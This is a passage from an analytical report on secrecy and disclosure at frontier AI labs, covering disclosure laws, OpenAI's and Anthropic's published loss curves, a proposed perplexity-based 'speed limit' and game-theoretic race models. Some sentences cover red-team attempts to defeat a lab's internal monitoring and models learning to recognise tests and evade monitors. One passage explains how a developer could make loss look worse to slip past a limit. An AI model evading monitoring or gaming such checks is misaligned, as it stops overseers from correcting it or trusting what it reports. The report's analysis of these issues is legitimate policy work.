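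Publishing the results of a hidden model can also help a company commercially. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's manuscripts could persuade people that the company is close to AGI, which would help before its planned stock market launch. Alpöge appears to have delayed his announcement until Anthropic's shares had begun trading, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This timing is weak evidence that Anthropic used the proof to sell its shares, since the company would have had more reason to announce it before trading began.

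### How rivals and governments reacted

OpenAI said it took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. Alpöge had been working on it with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, using both Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Buckmaster said OpenAI used the same approach to reach its answer. He and Alpöge alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

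The dispute is a small example of how a belief about someone else's progress can start a race. OpenAI did not need to know exactly how far the others had got. It had enough computing power to catch up quickly, and coming second would have earned it little credit. Researchers who think an AI company might use what they type into its products also have a reason to keep unfinished work out of those products.

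Mathematicians mostly asked for more openness. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. OpenAI followed some of this advice in its October release, but the Yang–Mills manuscript was still private later that month. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

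The Axios report drew calls for oversight from Democrats in Congress. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover companies' internal use of advanced models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already in effect, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Charnock and colleagues describe the main provisions on internal use in all three.

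| Rule | What a developer must provide | Who receives it | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and regular summaries of its assessments of that risk | The public sees the framework, and California's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | The developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests |
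| EU code of practice | A report on each covered model, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models | The EU's AI Office | Any public version can be a summary without sensitive commercial information |
| RAISE Act | A framework that covers internal use, and quarterly summaries of the risk | The public sees the framework, and the state gets the summaries | The summaries are confidential |

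SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers normally send their summaries every three months but may propose another reasonable schedule. A company that removes a trade secret from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years.

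SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

These rules leave a company a lot of freedom to keep a model secret. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the company makes it available to others. The EU code is voluntary, and the law behind it mainly covers models on the European market. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose or make public.

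The confidential summaries may help a state regulator, but they do nothing to reassure a competitor or a foreign government, which never sees them.

### Proposed disclosures and what they would cost

Charnock and colleagues propose more specific questions for companies to answer, in four categories. Each answer would cost the company something.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | Main cost |
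|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and what share of the computing for running models goes to internal ones | Competitors learn about new models and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work experts review | Competitors learn how the company does research, and regulators may object |
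| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Attackers may learn about weaknesses |
| Governance | Who can use the models, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour | Poor practices become known, so the company may avoid looking for them |

Charnock and colleagues propose starting with four disclosures that they think would do companies little harm. A company would describe the behaviour it watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safety measures it has in place. It would also report the share of changes to its training system that a human expert reviews. They suggest updating these disclosures every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes.

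To protect secrets, companies would give the public a summary and give regulators or trusted examiners the details. They could also report percentages instead of absolute amounts, but percentages can mislead. If internal models' share of a company's computing rises from 10% to 30% while its total computing grows by half, those models are using four and a half times as much computing as before, not three times. A competitor that sees only the percentages has to guess the real increase, and may assume the worst.

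Charnock and colleagues accept that competitors might race in response to such a figure, and suggest giving it privately when that seems likely. They do not estimate how much staff time and money reporting would take, but they expect most of it to be needed at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a procedure. They expect later reports to take fairly little, because companies already test their models and document the results.

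They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because false statements would remain on record. This seems too optimistic, since a record deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the truth. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, so a company that thought it had a 10% chance of being caught would expect a fine of at most $100,000 for each false statement. Damage to its reputation might cost far more, but that also depends on discovery.

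Outside examiners make discovery more likely. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks of using them inside the companies. Examiners with such access can check whether a company has described a model accurately, but they would also need records of the company's computing use to notice a model it had left out.

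## OpenAI publishes its training-loss figures, November 2026

On 22 November 2026, two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a graph of the training loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an unreleased internal model from that month. In 2023 the company had refused to disclose even GPT-4's size. Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more.

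### How log-perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over text that was not in its training data, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next.

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, 0.84, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e to the power of 0.84, or 2.3, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0.

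OpenAI probably uses natural logarithms too. Pachocki treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning software normally calculates with natural logarithms. This is an inference, because the long press summaries of the essay do not give the base. If OpenAI used base 2, GPT-4's figure of 0.91 would mean a perplexity of 1.9 instead of 2.5, but the order of the models and the ratios between their scores would not change.

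The table gives the main figures from the essay and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column is a geometric average, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
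| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | 50–51% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

These small reductions in loss compound over many tokens. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text of a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 gives it.

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki says answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do. Pachocki is cautious for the same reason, since OpenAI may not be testing for whatever ability appears next.

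### The limits Pachocki proposes

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes him giving a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a suitable milestone. Chain-of-thought monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

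He expects current methods of checking models to become less effective as models get better at recognising tests. He also thinks AI could find simple improvements that researchers have overlooked for years in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. These might lead to a rapid series of advances "as soon as 2027". He expects AI to help with safety research too, but doubts it will do so fast enough.

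Loss is a practical basis for a limit because developers can forecast it from small models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They can often tell early whether a large run will cross the limit, whereas they can test the finished model for dangerous skills only after training it. But as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, so the proposal does not yet restrict anyone, including OpenAI.

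Others had already called for a slower pace. AI company employees raised the subject in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for common safety standards, limits on the rate of progress, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the perplexity proposal as a way to further the accord's aim of common safety standards.

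### Technical objections

Most of the objections to perplexity as a common measure appear in Pachocki's own essay, and Mint's *Explained* reproduces them at length.

Developers test their models on different text. OpenAI's test is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model can predict code well but legal documents or Swahili less well. For *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from many kinds of text rather than assume that a score on one would carry over to others. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

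Developers also divide text into tokens differently. If one model reads a document as 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. An equally good model that reads the same document as 900 longer tokens has the same total, but its average is 1.00, so it looks worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it doesn't, and the new tokeniser divides code into fewer tokens, the graph understates the progress between those two models.

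Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* documents software that solves this problem by spreading each model's loss over the bytes of the original document, which are the same for every model. If the document in the example is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.32 bits per byte. But this method works only if both models are tested on the same document, and OpenAI's test text is private.

OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI tested every model on the same snapshot, so a small set is more likely to exaggerate the gaps between the models than to put them in the wrong order.

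Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because nobody knows how much of the text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest score were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about an eighth. A limit of 0.70 could therefore stop developers either fairly early or close to the best score pretraining can achieve.

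### Anthropic publishes its own curve

Anthropic responded within two weeks. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve, which begins with Claude 1, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

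*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. Readers can therefore see whether both companies sped up in the same year, but not which one is ahead.

Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on an internal Anthropic version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

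| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

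Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, for example by saving some of its best data for a stage after the measurement. If a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on) and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

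These are good arguments against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements" and had himself noted that loss leaves out later training. The disagreement is mostly about how much importance to give loss. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, so outsiders cannot easily check them either.

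The history of OpenAI's models offers some support to both men. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell quickly. A limit based only on loss would have missed the earlier gains but caught much of the progress in 2026.

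News reports from late November and early December mention no comparable figures from Google, Meta or xAI. Alexandr Wang of Meta called for urgent progress on safety around the time of Pachocki's essay, but Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports no loss figures from him.

### What rivals can infer from the disclosure

A competitor that had cut back on pretraining because the returns seemed to have run out can now see from the graph that OpenAI was still getting them. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. That gives competitors a reason to spend more on pretraining, which could speed up the race that Pachocki wants to slow.

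OpenAI lost something by publishing the figures, but a company that was bluffing would have lost less than an honest one. Made-up figures would give competitors no true information, and would hurt the company only if someone found out. The graph is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's position, although Pachocki's account of the mathematics results is consistent with the hundreds of manuscripts that outsiders can examine.

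OpenAI gave up information it could have kept, which is better evidence of its motive. But it also stood to gain, because the graph advertises a strong unreleased model. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI wanted to stay in the news and set the standard by which others report. OpenAI also stood to benefit from looking both powerful and careful, since the essay came three days after Anthropic's stock market debut and about a week after California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards.

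The motive would be easier to judge if outsiders knew who was ahead, which the published figures cannot show. Suppose OpenAI is at 0.76 and proposes a limit of 0.70. If its closest competitor would score 0.80 on the same test, OpenAI will reach the limit first and lose its lead while the competitor catches up. If the competitor is already at 0.72, the limit will stop it almost at once and give OpenAI time to catch up.

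A company gives up more by postponing a training run than by publishing a graph. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Unless someone can check, a company could claim a delay like this without giving up several weeks of progress.

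### What evaluators inside a company could check

Amodei wants federal law to require embedded evaluators, independent experts with much the same access as employees. Anthropic had already committed in September to admitting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

Unlike an outsider looking at the graph, an evaluator with that access could rerun the test behind a published loss figure, search the training data for the test text, and ask staff whether they had changed the training to make the score look worse. If the model had been trained on that text, its loss would be lower without any real improvement.

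Evaluators working in two companies could also compare the companies' models, which the published curves do not allow. They could have both models read the same documents and compare the results in bits per byte, using a method like Marin's. Neither company would have to show the other its model or private code. The evaluators could then publish only whether a model had crossed an agreed limit, which would reveal much less to competitors than a full curve.

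Some outsiders may already have seen such figures. METR's report on Anthropic is public only in redacted form, and Nathan Calvin, who commented on Pachocki's essay, strongly suspects that the full version contains Anthropic's loss scores. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he has no inside knowledge of this.

An evaluator would still need records of a company's computing use to find a model the company had left off its graph, and even small gaps in those records matter. An evaluator who could account for 95% of a company's 500,000 chips would have 25,000 unexplained, more than the 16,000 on which Meta trained one of its earlier models. The same records would help confirm that Anthropic had delayed its flagship run, although the evaluator would have to judge whether a continuing experiment was separate from that run.

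Competitors would also have to trust the evaluators. Two American companies might agree on an evaluator, or accept one that their government licensed. A Chinese company would have less reason to believe an evaluator that an American company let in and an American agency licensed, especially if the evaluator could not show anyone the evidence.

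## Race models: does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves while calling for slower AI development. But a company that learns it is only just ahead might skip a safety test rather than slow down. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models that let them change what the competitors know and keep everything else the same.

### Trading safety for speed

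*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can raise its score by neglecting safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random from 0 to µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners |
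| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). If the team wins, this is also the probability that it avoids a disaster |
| c − s | A team's score |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success |
| Δ | The difference in capability between the best team and the next |

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

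Suppose first that two teams are racing with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both plan to be completely safe, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning, and so its expected payoff, by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. It gains nothing from the cut, so both teams stay completely safe.

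If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks with safety than strong ones. A weak team will probably lose the race, and its own lack of safety matters only if it wins, so it has little reason not to cut corners.

If everyone knows everything, the leader has to stop the second team from overtaking it. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must reduce its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

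The table gives the general formulas for the winner's safety, which cannot exceed 1, and the resulting risk of disaster in two examples with two teams.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk if µ = 2 and e = 1 | Risk if µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

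In the first example, suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 1.1. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins with a 40% risk of disaster. If they know each other's, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk is 90%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe if it knows this, and still takes a 40% risk if it doesn't.

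On average, full information makes this example race less safe than private information does, because safety stops rising once the leader is 1 ahead, so larger leads can't offset close races. The average gap between the teams is 0.67, which would give the same average safety as private information if there were no limit. With the limit, the average falls to 0.58.

In the second example, skill matters little and the teams mind losing less. Even the stronger team is then fairly weak, so under private information the winner usually takes risks with safety. Full information is safer than private information in this case, but still less safe than complete ignorance.

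Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and more teams usually raise it. With five teams in the first example, the risk is 60% if nobody knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases. More teams do not raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is seldom the best of five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to reality in 2013, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. That assumption is less realistic now that developers can forecast the loss of a large model from small ones. Ignorance would also be a poor policy goal, since a developer that doesn't measure what its model can do can't tell whether the model is dangerous.

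Full information is unrealistic too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two countries may disagree about which is ahead. Outsiders can't compare the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, so the race between those companies falls somewhere between private and full information.

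### When the better competitor can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, with much the same choices and payoffs as before. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

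exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20.

When two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when the race is very decisive. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information if m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6.

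Luck matters most when the competitors are level. If two states are level, one that cuts its safety by 0.01 improves its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points when m is 20, but by only 1.25 points when m is 5. Two states that know they are level therefore become much more careful as m falls. States that don't know each other's capabilities are usually some distance apart, so a fall in m at first changes their chances much less and gives them less reason to change their behaviour.

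This result depends on the numbers chosen. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% for this example whether information is private or public. The extra danger from public information must therefore fade again when m is very large.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose their capabilities while a field is new and progress is unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer near the end of a race. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how decisive a race is, and suggest judging this by how confident researchers are about their progress. By that standard, OpenAI's ability to forecast its models' loss might indicate a decisive race, in which disclosure does harm. But accurate forecasts of loss don't show that a small lead is enough to win, and Google's experience after inventing the transformer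 suggests that it may not be.

In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets less of the benefit, so both become less careful. This version may fit AI better, since several companies are using powerful models internally at the same time.

### Misjudging a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how competitors' beliefs affect a race. Stafford and colleagues (2021) found that a competitor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which makes the race more dangerous than if the competitor knew the truth. Bimpikis and colleagues (2019) found that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

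In the earlier two-team example, overestimating a rival is much more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a leader with a capability of 1.2 faces a rival at 0.2 but believes the rival is at 1.1, much as the Americans overestimated the German bomb project. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 instead of 1, creating an unnecessary 90% risk of disaster. If the leader instead thinks a rival at 1.1 is at 0.2, it chooses complete safety. A rival that knows this can win the race with a safety level just below 0.9, so the risk is about 10%.

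Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race to build intercontinental missiles as a historical case of overestimation. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States rapidly built its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with about 40 American ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning how few the Soviet Union had. The programme continued after its original justification had gone, as the Manhattan Project did after the Strasbourg papers.

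Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare the Soviet satellite Sputnik, whose public launch in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own programme, with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which did not set off a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they chose them to fit. The model also describes neglecting safety, which is different from building more missiles or satellites quickly.

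### What rivals do when one laboratory slows

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three AI laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

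Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers H by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of laboratories (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ is how strongly the prize favours early arrival (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain (0.5). The total is about 0.083. Most of it comes from the second term, the reward for getting ahead of the others. The first term is three times the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If one rule bound all three, they would accept a delay that lowered H by only 0.0025.

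At full speed, each laboratory spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one laboratory slows down.

| Research share of the laboratory that slows | Research share its rivals then choose | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three slow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
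| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little, but the laboratory achieves only 27–30% of what a rule for all three would. Whether they slow down at all depends on the prize. With the prize Gan assumes, rivals slow down only after a large cut in one laboratory's research and don't respond to a small one. If the prize is smaller, they respond to a small cut by speeding up.

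In this model, a short delay only slightly reduces the chance of winning the prize. If a laboratory arrives six weeks after two equal rivals, its chance falls from 33% to about 31%. Anthropic's announced delay was at least six weeks.

Few of these numbers are measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumed that laboratories spend 50% on capability research, then chose κ so that the model would produce that figure. The model can therefore show only how strong the prize would have to be for laboratories to race this fast, not whether they do. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, no value of κ can produce the assumed speed.

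The benefit of delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn in a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. Gan chose a value that fits another AI Futures Project judgement, that strict regulation would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. If safety research were a quarter less productive, laboratories would spend 95% on capability and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 89%.

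### Agreements and hidden progress

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a speed only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. They risk a disaster when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At some higher levels of danger, equally advanced firms both pause when their capability is slightly above what is safe, but race when it is far above.

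According to Gan's summary of this model, hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The earlier models leave out this important argument against secrecy. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once and cannot make agreements, so they can use information about a rival only to compete. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back. Disclosing OpenAI's loss curve might therefore be harmful by itself but useful as part of an agreement with evaluators who can check it.

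Sharing methods is different from revealing a lead. In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings immediately slows the race, partly because it removes private leads. It also means that each laboratory's research moves all the others forward, so each takes account of the whole hazard it adds. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the opposite result for teams that know they are exactly level: they take no safety precautions, because no team has a lead to give up for safety. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still break a tie by cutting corners, while laboratories that share everything in Gan's model have no private way to get ahead. Real laboratories could publish their methods and still compete by skipping tests.

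### When a laboratory gains from opening its research

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model which developers would choose to publish. In their model, each developer wants to maximise its position relative to its best competitor. A developer that opens its AI system gains recruits and improvements from outsiders, but competitors can also use what it releases. Opening is worthwhile if the developer gains more than it adds to the position of whichever competitor ends up best.

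Suppose three developers have invented scores of 100, 95 and 60. If the leader opens its model, it gains 3 points but the second developer gains 6, so the lead shrinks from 5 points to 2. If the last developer opens its model, it gains 5 points and the leader gains only 1, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 36. The leader gains little because it already knows most of what it could learn from the model. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are well behind have the most reason to open their models when everyone else's are closed.

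This fits Meta's decision to release Llama while others led, and its later decision to keep stronger AI models private. But Mladenovic and colleagues do not test their model on data, and they assume that every developer knows how much it and its competitors would gain. The developers in the model care only about scientific progress, so it ignores Meta's commercial reasons for giving Llama away. It also leaves out the risk of disaster, so it can't show whether openness makes a race safer. But if the model is right, voluntary publication will reveal least about the leading developers, whose progress worries others most.

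### Simulation games

Unlike competitors in these models, players in simulation games can steal research or break a promise in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI.

Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two political actions and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of possible technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its actions and research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. Each team's scores for military strength, political influence and ability to carry out cyberattacks affect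 whether its actions succeed.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games", though this is the facilitators' observation, not a measured rate. Governments stole more often than companies, usually by cyberattack but sometimes by bribing staff. In the later stages, one side often led in research while the other was better at cyberattacks, so a theft on the last turn could suddenly bring the two sides level.

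Deception was common too. A typical company might sign a treaty not to advance AI until the necessary safety work was done, then continue the research in secret. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research resources chose to cheat. Teams found it easier to cheat if they had put less effort into verification.

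The players' companies almost always raced when all research was public. But secrecy could also be destabilising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that military build-ups sometimes caused less instability than cyber build-ups, possibly because teams could see only the military ones.

No team in these games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator almost always offered that choice. This may have been because the players wanted to win and knew the game was about to end, whereas a real company would have to live with the consequences. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since at least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

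The rules also encourage some of the behaviour the study reports. They include secret actions, a score for cyberattacks and technologies that a team can steal, so the frequency of theft partly reflects the design. A player who steals model weights in the game doesn't risk prison or a trade war. The facilitators could also influence events because they decided whether many actions succeeded.

The three facilitators who ran the sessions also helped design the game and wrote the study with a colleague. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They had also exchanged impressions for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk.

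The games can reveal moves that a mathematical model has left out, such as a theft that lets a competitor far behind catch up with the leader, but they can't be used to estimate how often real governments would make those moves. A better test would be to run the same scenario many times with randomly assigned rules, such as public research in half the games and secret research in the other half, and have observers who did not design the game record each theft and broken agreement.

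## DeepSeek: open papers and suspicion about hidden means

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, publishes far more detail than OpenAI does about how it trains its models, and lets anyone download them. American companies and officials still accuse it of hiding which chips it uses and of copying American models.

### What the V3 and R1 papers disclose

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which it had trained to reason step by step before answering.

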